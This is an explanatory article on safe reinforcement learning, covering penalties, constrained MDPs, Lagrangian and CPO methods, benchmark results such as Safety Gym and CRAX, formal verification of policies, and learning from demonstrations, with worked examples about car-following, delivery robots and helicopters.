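# Safe reinforcement learning without formal verification: where agents get their knowledge of safe behaviour, and the case for verified policies

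## What is safe reinforcement learning, and why does it need outside knowledge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors would do real damage, such as driving, flying a drone or setting the dose of a drug. Some of these errors are too harmful to make even once, so the agent has to get at least part of its information about what to avoid from somewhere other than its own accidents.

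### Learning to follow a car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a sensible distance behind the car in front. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used a simplified version as its test case, which is simple enough to illustrate the field's basic terms. The *state* is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice. Here it consists of two numbers, the gap between the cars and the rate at which that gap changes. The agent has three *actions*: brake with a fixed force, accelerate with a fixed force, or hold the current relative speed. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number the designer chooses to express how well things are going. A designer might award 1 point for every step at which the car stays usefully close to the one in front, and subtract 100 for a collision.

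The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ affects safety because a low value gives distant crashes little weight. Even with γ at 0.9, a 100-point penalty for a collision ten steps ahead counts as only about 35 points. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. In the car example, a policy can make the car crash, fall so far behind that it loses the leader, or follow steadily. States, actions, rewards and the rule that takes one state to the next form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for such problems. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

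Q-learning, one of the simplest methods for finding a good policy, keeps a table that estimates the return for every pair of state and action, and corrects the entries as rewards come in. At the start the table holds no information, so the agent has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn from them. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. If an agent chooses at random on one step in ten and has three actions available, it will fail to brake on about one in fifteen of the steps where its table ranks braking first, including steps where only braking prevents a crash.

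Whether that matters depends on where the learning happens. In a simulator, the follower can crash ten thousand times without doing any harm, and only the finished policy has to be safe. On a real road, any of those crashes could do harm. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that many practical tasks have no reliable simulator, and that a car learning in the real world would have to hit a post to learn to avoid it. A method can be safe in use but not during training, or the reverse. As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, many algorithms that learn under explicit safety constraints satisfy them only once learning has converged, and may violate them before then.

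### The 2015 definition and its two families

The definition that most later work starts from doesn't settle whether safety must hold during training, deployment or both. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined the subject as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. Under a literal reading, a method that crashes throughout training but drives well afterwards counts as safe reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) require agents to satisfy constraints during both training and deployment, a much stricter standard that many of the field's algorithms cannot meet.

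García and Fernández sorted the methods into two families, and the division still works as a map of the older literature.

One family of methods adds some notion of risk to the objective the agent maximises, but leaves exploration much as before. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst possible return instead of their average. García and Fernández illustrate this with an example from Heger's work of 1994, in which one policy averages a return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ. The first policy's return can fall to 44 + 2γ, while the second returns 310 + 2γ every time, so a cautious designer would choose the second. The criterion can be too cautious, and Gaskett found it extremely pessimistic in a later test on a simulated cliff. A risk-sensitive criterion subtracts a penalty for variance in the return or for the probability of reaching an error state. A constrained criterion maximises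 return while keeping some other expected quantity within a bound, and according to Kushwaha and colleagues this has become the prevalent approach. Apart from the constrained ones, most methods in this family aim for a safe final policy and do little about accidents during learning.

The other family keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores. Some of its methods bring in external knowledge. For the car, an engineer could fill the table with rough values before learning starts, derive a policy offline from recordings of human drivers, or have an instructor advise the agent as it learns. Other methods guide exploration with a measure of risk that the agent learns for itself, for instance by avoiding states where its predictions keep going wrong. García and Fernández pointed out that these risk estimates become accurate only after a good deal of learning, although the agent needs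 them most in its early steps. The two families also overlap, because changing an agent's objective changes which actions it tries.

### Three grades of assurance

The map sorts methods by how they work but doesn't show how far we can rely on the results. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sets out three levels for judging this, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same three to sort the field. We can write the safety requirement as a function c that must not exceed zero. If the follower must stay at least two metres from the leader, c is two metres minus the gap.

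A **soft constraint** encourages c ≤ 0 without ensuring it. The designer can penalise violations in the objective or cap the expected total cost over a trip. Brunke and colleagues place both approaches at this lowest level. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the cap is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the cap. But soft constraints need no explicit model of the car or the road, because the agent learns about safety from experience. Krasowski and colleagues recommend them where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

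A **probabilistic guarantee** is a proof, under stated assumptions, that c ≤ 0 holds with at least some probability p. In Brunke and colleagues' version, p applies to each time step separately. If p is 0.999 and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is only about 37%. Methods at this level rely on a probabilistic model, or build one from data, and they suit cases where nobody can put firm bounds on measurement and modelling errors.

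A **hard guarantee** is a proof, again under stated assumptions, that c ≤ 0 always holds, and Krasowski and colleagues require this in training as well as in use. Proving it requires a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. The model can be much simpler than reality, provided it includes too much possible behaviour rather than too little. Engineers often weaken the requirement to "legal" safety, which excludes unavoidable accidents caused by other road users, so a follower with this kind of hard guarantee can still crash.

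All three grades are relative to what the designer wrote down. According to Brunke and colleagues, guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. Could an agent do without such assumptions and find out what is dangerous instead?

### Why an agent cannot start from nothing

García and Fernández argued that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, and the same point appears in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). Some of these states are traps, from which no later action can recover. An agent that has to avoid traps from the beginning therefore needs knowledge that did not come from its own interaction with the world.

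In the car example, the problem starts before the collision. A follower closing too fast at too short a gap will hit the leader however hard it brakes, but the agent receives no penalty until the collision a few steps later. Basic Q-learning then passes that penalty back through the table one step at a time, so the agent may need several crashes from the same approach before its estimates show where it should have braked.

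*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes the simplest form of the problem, called the "Heaven or Hell problem". An agent faces two untried actions, one with unboundedly good results and the other with unboundedly bad results. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no algorithm can do better than guess. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that rewards are bounded, that the world resets after each attempt, or that every state remains reachable from every other. Each of these assumptions makes every mistake recoverable.

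In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens without that assumption. They considered agents that eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, because it can never rule out that some rare, untried course of action is better. They proved that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. (The strongest version of the theorem assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever.) If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean a severe loss of ability in general. The definition of optimality also compares the agent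 only with the best policy available from its present position, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can still meet it.

The theorem is limited as evidence about cars. It concerns agents whose designers rule out no computable universe in advance, and engineers don't design cruise controls that way. It supports the claim that *some* prior knowledge is necessary but doesn't establish how much, and very little may do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, gives an example in which "a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers" is enough to tell which of two options is safer.

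### Can inference take the place of accidents?

The weak step in García and Fernández's argument is the claim that an agent must visit a state before it can label it. People learn that cliffs are dangerous without falling off them. Similarly, an agent that has watched the gap to the vehicle ahead shrink from forty metres to twenty could infer that five would be worse without hitting that vehicle.

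Liaw and Plaut make this exact. They assume that the rewards in two situations a distance d apart differ by at most L times d. Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the agent has earned 0.8 at a gap of forty metres. Then it will earn at least 0.3 at thirty-five metres, so the step is safe to try. The agent can extend the region it trusts in small steps. It may also decline to act, for a reward of exactly zero, and it starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions. Under these assumptions, its average shortfall against the best possible choices goes to zero over time.

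However, the result depends on all three assumptions. Few drivers can "decline to act" at motorway speed. The limit on how quickly rewards change is most doubtful near a collision, where it is most needed, because a gap of one centimetre and a gap of zero are nearly the same situation with very different rewards. A designer could fix this by scoring the speed of impact instead of whether contact occurs, but that requires knowledge about collisions. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall vanishes if every situation the agent meets is far from the familiar ones.

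An agent that can ask for help still needs assumptions about its problem to stay safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent consult a mentor and assume that advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones. They show that, even under this assumption, an algorithm in general either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. It can avoid both outcomes when the mentor's behaviour comes from a sufficiently simple class of policies. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this positive result to settings where actions have permanent effects.

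An agent can also avoid real accidents by learning a model of the world and having the accidents there. Kazantzidis and colleagues do this with a driving game in which a person deliberately steers a simulated car off the road. But the simulator is built from recordings, and they advise that these include real failures from the past or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. Vignola and colleagues, who refine a model while acting in the real system, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". Their own proofs assume an initial model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe for every version of the world within that bound.

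So the argument holds in a weaker form. An agent can label states it has never visited only by assuming something about how they relate to visited ones, and experience of the safe region alone does not establish that assumption. Every learner has to generalise somehow, so "outside knowledge" is partly another name for ordinary inductive bias. But mistakes are harder to recover from in some settings than in others. A chess program with a wrong bias loses some games and is then corrected, while a car with a wrong bias about braking distance may crash before it can be corrected. It therefore seems worth asking which outside knowledge an agent has and what supports it.

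### Formal verification and the "ad-hoc" remark

Formal verification, one way of supporting such knowledge, means proving mathematically that a system, as a model describes it, has a stated property. For the car, an engineer writes down equations for how gap and relative speed change, the rules by which the controller may brake or accelerate, and the property "the gap never falls below zero". The proof must show that the property holds from any permitted starting state, after any number of rounds of decision and motion. Software can check every step of the proof. The proof covers all of the infinitely many journeys that the model allows, whereas testing covers only a sample. But it applies only to the model, so if the real brakes are weaker than the equations imply, the car may still crash even though the theorem is true.

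Fulton and Platzer wrote that they constrain a learning agent's exploration using verification results, whereas the earlier methods in García and Fernández's survey drew on "more ad-hoc sources of knowledge" about safe action. They replaced policies that people merely believe to be safe with a *verified safe policy*, a set of allowed actions in each state with a computer-checked proof that those actions keep the modelled system safe. The agent can still learn which of the allowed actions brings the most reward. They also added monitors, themselves proved correct, that check while the system runs whether its observed behaviour still fits the model. When it does not, the agent may try unverified actions, because a proof about the wrong model no longer justifies the limits.

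Ad hoc safety knowledge is guidance about safe action that no proof supports, such as a hand-tuned penalty, a driver's recordings, an instructor's advice or a rule of thumb about following distance. The label refers only to the lack of proof, and good advice from an experienced driver may well prevent more crashes than a theorem about a poor model. Not everything outside formal verification is ad hoc. Vignola and colleagues verify no controller, but they have a probabilistic guarantee and state its assumptions. Fulton and Platzer's proof still depends on outside knowledge, because it takes as given the equations of motion, the list of actions and the definition of a collision, all of which come from engineers.

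## Can penalties and constraints make an agent safe?

The simplest form of ad hoc safety knowledge is a penalty, the number of points an agent loses when it has an accident. A designer can add one in a single line of code, without a model of the road or an instructor. Most of the more elaborate methods in this area are better ways to choose the size of the penalty, or to have an algorithm choose it.

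### How large does a penalty have to be?

Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points each time it takes a shortcut but crashes once in 1,000 tries. A penalty of P points per crash lowers the shortcut's average value by P/1,000, so a robot that maximises expected return will avoid the shortcut only if the penalty exceeds 10,000. A designer might well choose 5,000, which looks severe beside a gain of 10, but the fully trained robot would still take the shortcut.

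Discounting raises the required penalty. With γ at 0.99, a crash 200 steps after the robot commits to the shortcut counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰ of its penalty, or about 13%, so the penalty has to be about 7.5 times larger, at nearly 75,000. To set it correctly, the designer must know how often the shortcut leads to a crash, how long the crash takes to happen and how much the shortcut gains, which are largely the things the robot was going to learn.

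A designer without these figures could set an enormous penalty, but rare, enormous penalties are hard to learn from. Suppose a Q-learning agent moves each table entry a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and the penalty is 10,000, which gives the shortcut an average value of exactly zero. Before its first crash the agent rates the shortcut at +10, and it has a 61% chance of making 500 trips without a crash. The first crash drops the entry to about −990. Bringing it back above zero would take 44 trips without a crash, and an agent that mostly picks its highest-rated action will rarely make them. The agent therefore overrates the shortcut until its first crash and mostly avoids it afterwards. In harder tasks, where random early behaviour constantly hits obstacles, a heavy penalty can teach the agent to stand still before it has discovered that moving earns reward.

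Ray, Achiam and Amodei made the general case against fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). No formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. One Atari agent kept causing accidents although it lost points for each one.

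### Worst cases and variance

One response is to change how the agent evaluates returns, for example by judging each action by its worst possible return instead of its average. In Heger's example, an agent that does this gives up one point of average return to avoid a possible loss of 266.

The difficulty is that Heger's algorithm, as García and Fernández describe it, replaces a table entry only when the new result is lower, so one bad outcome permanently lowers an action's value, however unlikely that outcome was. This explains why Gaskett found the algorithm extremely pessimistic on his simulated cliff. He judged that such pessimism could do more harm than good. He then tried a compromise that gave equal weight to the best and the worst next action, but it was about as pessimistic, although the agent did sometimes reach its goal. The problem would be worse on a real road, where nearly every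 action could in principle end in a fatal crash, because a criterion based only on the worst case cannot rank actions whose worst cases are the same.

Heger also proposed ignoring bad returns whose probability is below some threshold α. This makes the learner less cautious, but it can again choose actions that rarely end in disaster. If α is 1 in 500, the delivery robot ignores a crash that happens once in 1,000 trips and takes the shortcut.

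Risk-sensitive objectives usually subtract some multiple of the variance of the return, but variance is a poor measure of danger. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points has about the same variance (100,000) as a coin toss to win or lose 316 points. Unexpectedly good returns also increase variance, and a robot that crashes in the same way on every trip has zero variance. Geibel and Wysotzki replaced variance with the probability of ending in an error state, which is much closer to what a designer cares about. But García and Fernández point out that an agent has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate this probability.

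### Setting a budget instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process separates harm from reward. Alongside the reward r, the agent receives a cost c, often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent then has to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

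Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. Engineers already write such requirements as limits, and harm usually has a level below which further reductions no longer matter much. A constraint can express that level, but a fixed penalty per accident cannot. They also conjectured that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "Do not strike a human" applies equally to robots that assemble different products. Critics replied that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues answered that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, which is reasonable but leaves the agent exposed to any gaps in the data.

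In a small example of the new problem, the robot has a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and a slow route with a reward of 4 and no cost. Its average cost per trip can be at most 1. If it must always use the same route, it has to take the slow one and earn 4. If it tosses a coin before each trip, it earns 7 on average, at an average cost of exactly 1. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject with the general result that the best policy under constraints may have to be random. In this case, the best policy takes the fast, unsafe route half the time, because taking it less often would earn less.

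### How the Lagrangian method finds the penalty

The Lagrangian method, a widely used way to solve such problems, turns the budget back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost C with the budget and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

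where α is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.5. A batch with an average cost of 60 raises λ to 0.85, so the next policy update gives more weight to avoiding cost. If the average cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the agent can afford to be bolder. Any standard learning algorithm can do the policy updates. Combined with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, the result is PPO-Lagrangian.

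In theory, some fixed multiplier λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier theorists' warning that finding it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". The two routes show one reason. At λ = 3 both score 4, so the robot has no preference between them. When λ is below 3, the robot always takes the fast route and goes over budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 3, it always takes the slow route, so λ falls again. λ can settle near 3 while the robot keeps switching between the two routes.

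In large problems, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier similarly oscillates and overshoots, causing the agent to violate its constraint during training. The multiplier is in effect a running total of how far cost has exceeded its limit, so it is still low when cost begins to climb and still high after cost has come down. Their remedy, a PID controller from control engineering, adds one term for the present excess and another for how fast cost is changing. More recently, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a different controller and reports better constraint satisfaction with a shorter lag. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used an update designed to stop the multiplier jumping between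 extremes, and met their average-cost budgets in all six settings they tested.

### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method reacts after cost has gone over budget, whereas constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep cost within budget at every update. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes how CPO updates a policy. CPO considers only policies close to the current one, because its estimates of reward and cost come from data that the current policy collected. Among these, it looks for the policy with the highest reward whose predicted cost is within budget. If none qualifies, it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

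With a neural network the algorithm can only approximate this search, so the new policy's actual cost may exceed the prediction. The recovery step also has a flaw when the budget is zero, which Wagner and colleagues demonstrate with a tiny decision problem. The problem is like a junction that the agent has to enter to earn any reward, and where one of two moves is dangerous. The best policy enters and makes the safe move. But as long as the agent sometimes makes the dangerous move, entering the junction adds to expected cost, and no CPO update makes entry more likely. If the agent initially enters one time in ten, it can never earn more than a tenth of the available reward.

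### Why a budget is not a ban

If each crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a fleet of robots making 10,000 trips a day could crash 100 times a day and stay within budget. When costs are discounted, as in the formula above, the number can be higher, because with γ at 0.99 a crash at step 200 counts as only 0.13.

An average also hides how harm is distributed. An average cost of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread for a simulated car that has to reach a goal. Under CPO the average cost was 16.75, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more. A PID Lagrangian version had a lower average, 13.72, but a worse extreme, with 1% of episodes at 83 or above. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026)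 object to expected-cost limits because they spread the danger of one moment over the whole journey, although a collision takes only a single time step.

A designer can constrain the tail of the cost distribution directly, for example by limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, or can set the budget to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero would mean that violations have probability zero, so the constraint would amount to a ban. This is mathematically sound, but the algorithms handle it badly. Under a zero budget the excess C − d can never be negative, so the Lagrangian multiplier can never fall. According to Wagner and colleagues, the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value, which can permit unsafe behaviour if it is too low or leave the agent permanently overcautious if it is too high.

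### Safety Gym, 2019

For several years the main test of these methods was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks that accompanied Ray and colleagues' paper. A robot, which can be a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo, has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter combine to give 18 environments with constraints. The agent receives a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode.

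Each algorithm's scores are relative to those of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Averaged over the 18 tasks, CPO exceeded the cost budget by 59% as much as PPO did, and two Lagrangian methods by only about 2% to 3% as much. This was a surprise because the 2017 paper had found the opposite ranking. But the Lagrangian methods kept only 24% and 33% of PPO's return, while CPO kept 78%. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no return, so its good safety score there came from an agent that had not learned the task. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark built on Safety Gym, also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest, while CPO-type methods kept more of the reward but were less safe.

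These results are from the end of training. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly on budget throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues considered this a basic limit of agents that learn without a model of the world or a store of past experience, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A cost function lets an agent recognise an accident that has happened, but contains no information about how to predict one.

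### How often do current methods exceed their budgets?

Safety Gym has successors, chiefly Safety-Gymnasium, but researchers still use the budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, for instance in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026). Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues built a much faster benchmark in *CRAX* (2026), with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 in all. They trained each algorithm ten times per task, for 500 million steps per run, again with a budget of 25.

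| Algorithm | Tasks on which average cost stayed under 25 (of 24) | Tasks with the highest return among safe algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O (penalty weight rises while cost is over budget) | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS (a relative of CPO) | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO (alternates between improving reward and reducing cost) | 14 | 3 |
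| Sauté (tells the agent how much budget is left) | 6 | 1 |

The fixed penalty kept seven of the eight easiest tasks within budget but only two of the eight hardest. As in the shortcut example, a penalty that is adequate in one setting can be far too low in another. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable but again earned less reward. Sauté did poorly, although the paper that introduced it reported an average cost of just 0.22 on the car task. This suggests that a method's results in its original paper may not hold elsewhere.

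Spoor and colleagues got less reassuring results from 2,480 training runs on Safety-Gymnasium. On four navigation tasks, with cost budgets of 10 and 25, they compared the ordinary Lagrangian update, the PID version and the best fixed multiplier they could find. Of the 24 average costs, 11 were over budget, most by a small amount. The ordinary update met the budget of 10 on every task and exceeded the budget of 25 on three, by less than 2 points each time. Small overshoots like these would be expected of a method that steers towards the limit instead of staying clear of it, and a designer could allow for them by setting a lower budget. The PID version, which was designed to reduce violations, failed more seriously on the goal task, where its average cost was 27 against a budget of 10.

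Results are much worse when the budget is zero. Wagner and colleagues trained ten constrained algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and counted the episodes without any violation. When the task was to steer the point robot to goals, the share of such episodes ranged from 15% to 88% across algorithms, and the six algorithms above 75% had returns near or below zero. CPO did succeed on a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, with no violations and a good return. Wagner and colleagues' own method completed 68% of point-robot episodes safely while doing useful work, but they recommend adding further safeguards before deployment.

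Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also set the budget to zero, and had an adversary push the simulated robots towards failure. PPO-Lagrangian incurred some cost on all 11 of their tasks. The average cost per test run was below 5 on ten tasks and 153 on the other, with a standard deviation of 341 across five training runs. Four nearly clean runs and one disastrous one would produce figures like these. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune the older algorithms generously, but both found that a zero budget does not deliver zero violations in practice.

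### Does it come down to tuning?

Wagner and colleagues describe the performance of Lagrangian methods as highly sensitive to their settings, and Spoor and colleagues say the same of the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues trained agents at 25 fixed multiplier values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and the best value varied greatly from task to task. A given budget can also rule out most of the useful behaviour in one task and barely matter in another. Neither the ordinary multiplier update nor the PID version was consistently best.

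In Tomilin and colleagues' sweeps, by contrast, cost stayed close to the budget under most settings for PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant and FOCOPS. Reward varied instead, mainly in response to settings unrelated to safety. On one box-pushing task, tightening PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy raised the return from around 30 to 81.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Results are sensitive to the value of a fixed multiplier because nothing corrects a bad choice, whereas an automatic update corrects it but sacrifices some reward. This works when the budget is 25 and the method can err on either side, but it cannot work the same way when the budget is zero. Small samples add to the disagreement. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three training runs per task and 22% with five. The 2019 Safety Gym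 comparison used three.

### Where soft constraints are good enough

Penalties and constraints can still be a reasonable choice because they need no model of the world. The agents in Wagner and colleagues' tests handled up to 88 sensor readings without any equations of motion. Someone only has to recognise a violation after it happens, which is usually far easier than predicting one.

Penalties and constraints also suit problems in which a single violation does little harm. Wagner and colleagues, who argue for stricter methods elsewhere, consider a positive budget appropriate for battery use or wear and tear. García and Fernández describe an early example from outside robotics, a tax collection system that Abe and colleagues deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance. The system learned under legal, business and resource constraints. For a delivery robot that sometimes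 brushes against a hedge, a monthly limit on scratches probably reflects what its owner wants better than an outright ban.

These methods are harder to defend when a single violation would be a disaster and the agent trains in the real world. García and Fernández objected in 2015 that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and the objection still applies to the newer algorithms. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment. Ray and colleagues expected that assumption to fail more often as agents took on work with people, which is hard to simulate well.

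## Can demonstrations, recorded data and simulators make exploration safe?

An agent that learns from penalties needs some violations to learn from. It would need fewer if it could start with experience gathered by others. The three main ways to use such experience are to copy a teacher's behaviour into the learner before it explores, to fit a model or a policy to demonstrations, and to train a cautious policy on recorded or simulated data and let the agent improve on it later.

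### Starting from a teacher

An engineer can fill in the car's Q-learning table from recordings of a person driving, so that braking already has the highest value when the gap is short. García and Fernández describe several versions of this idea. In one, Song and colleagues chose the starting values for agents crossing a grid, and the agents then hit obstacles far less often.

Teachers also helped Martín H. and de Lope win the helicopter task of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, in which programs had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering. The winners used an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of candidate policies, varies them at random and retains the best. The first population included several neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and later generations could depart from these only slightly. Crashes carried such large penalties that the winning program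 can't have crashed much. But the competition scored only performance after the learning phase, so the result is weak evidence about safety during learning. García and Fernández call a related method by Koppejan and Whiteson "somewhat ad-hoc" and suited to a specialised set of environments.

They see two general problems with starting from a teacher. The recordings may leave out important states, and the agent may then settle on a mediocre policy. Once the agent starts exploring, it can also reach states the teacher never visited, where it has no information about how to act, and this greatly increases the risk of damage. Filling in the table doesn't change the exploration rule, so the agent will still take some random actions, however highly the table ranks braking. Experience from a related task can replace the teacher, but the agent has to learn that task first and may not be able to do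 so safely.

### Abbeel and Ng's helicopter

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) proposed a form of *apprenticeship learning* that lets an agent with a teacher learn without deliberate exploration. E³, a leading algorithm of the time with a performance guarantee, seeks out states where it cannot yet predict what will happen, which could easily crash a real helicopter. In Abbeel and Ng's method, a teacher first demonstrates the task. The algorithm then fits a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings, finds the best policy for that model, and uses it to fly the helicopter. If the policy performs about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new flight data to the recordings, refits the model and tries again.

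If the new policy flies worse than the teacher, the model must have overestimated it. In the model, the policy scored at least as well as the teacher's, or the algorithm would have chosen the teacher's instead, and the model predicts the teacher's results accurately because the recordings cover them. The flight must therefore have passed through states that the model describes badly, and the new data improve the model in those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy at least nearly as good as the teacher's, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

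The guarantee limits the number of flights that perform poorly, but it does not rule out crashes among them. Abbeel and Ng argued for safety on practical grounds, saying that a policy that tries to fly well is usually gentler than one that seeks out unfamiliar situations, and that none of the dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot did so to explore the helicopter's limits, moving the control sticks through their extremes, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

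By 2010, a helicopter using this approach could perform aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can fly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, started with 20 minutes of general flight data and about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, typically using the best five. No demonstration was perfect, but the pilot's faults differed from one to the next, so an algorithm could estimate the path he had intended. They then refined the model with data from the first autonomous flights, which reduced the root-mean-square position error on one airshow routine from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The helicopter also made 25 landings with the engine off, all without damage.

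Twenty-five successes in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The 2005 theory also assumed that some setting of the model's parameters describes the helicopter correctly, which Abbeel and colleagues thought "highly unlikely" for the real machine. The method worked anyway, perhaps partly because the task was narrower than free exploration: the controllers had to stay close to a path that a pilot had more or less flown already.

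### How small errors compound

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each state. If a driving policy trained this way makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, and mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

A car that drifts towards the kerb enters a situation missing from a good driver's recordings, so the policy has no example of how to get back. In a run of 1,000 steps, a policy that corrects every mistake at once will be off course for one step on average. If the same policy never recovers, it will be off course for about 368 steps on average. In a run of 100 steps, that average is only about 5, so a run ten times as long has about 75 times as many steps off course.

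*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives an error bound for behaviour cloning that generally grows with the square of the task's length. The bound grows only linearly if an expert labels the states the learner reaches, as in DAgger. But this requires live human advice during training, and the learner still has to reach bad states before anyone can label them.

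The worst case is much worse when actions are continuous, like steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system settles by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The learner has to copy the expert closely, but the correction that steadies one system destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

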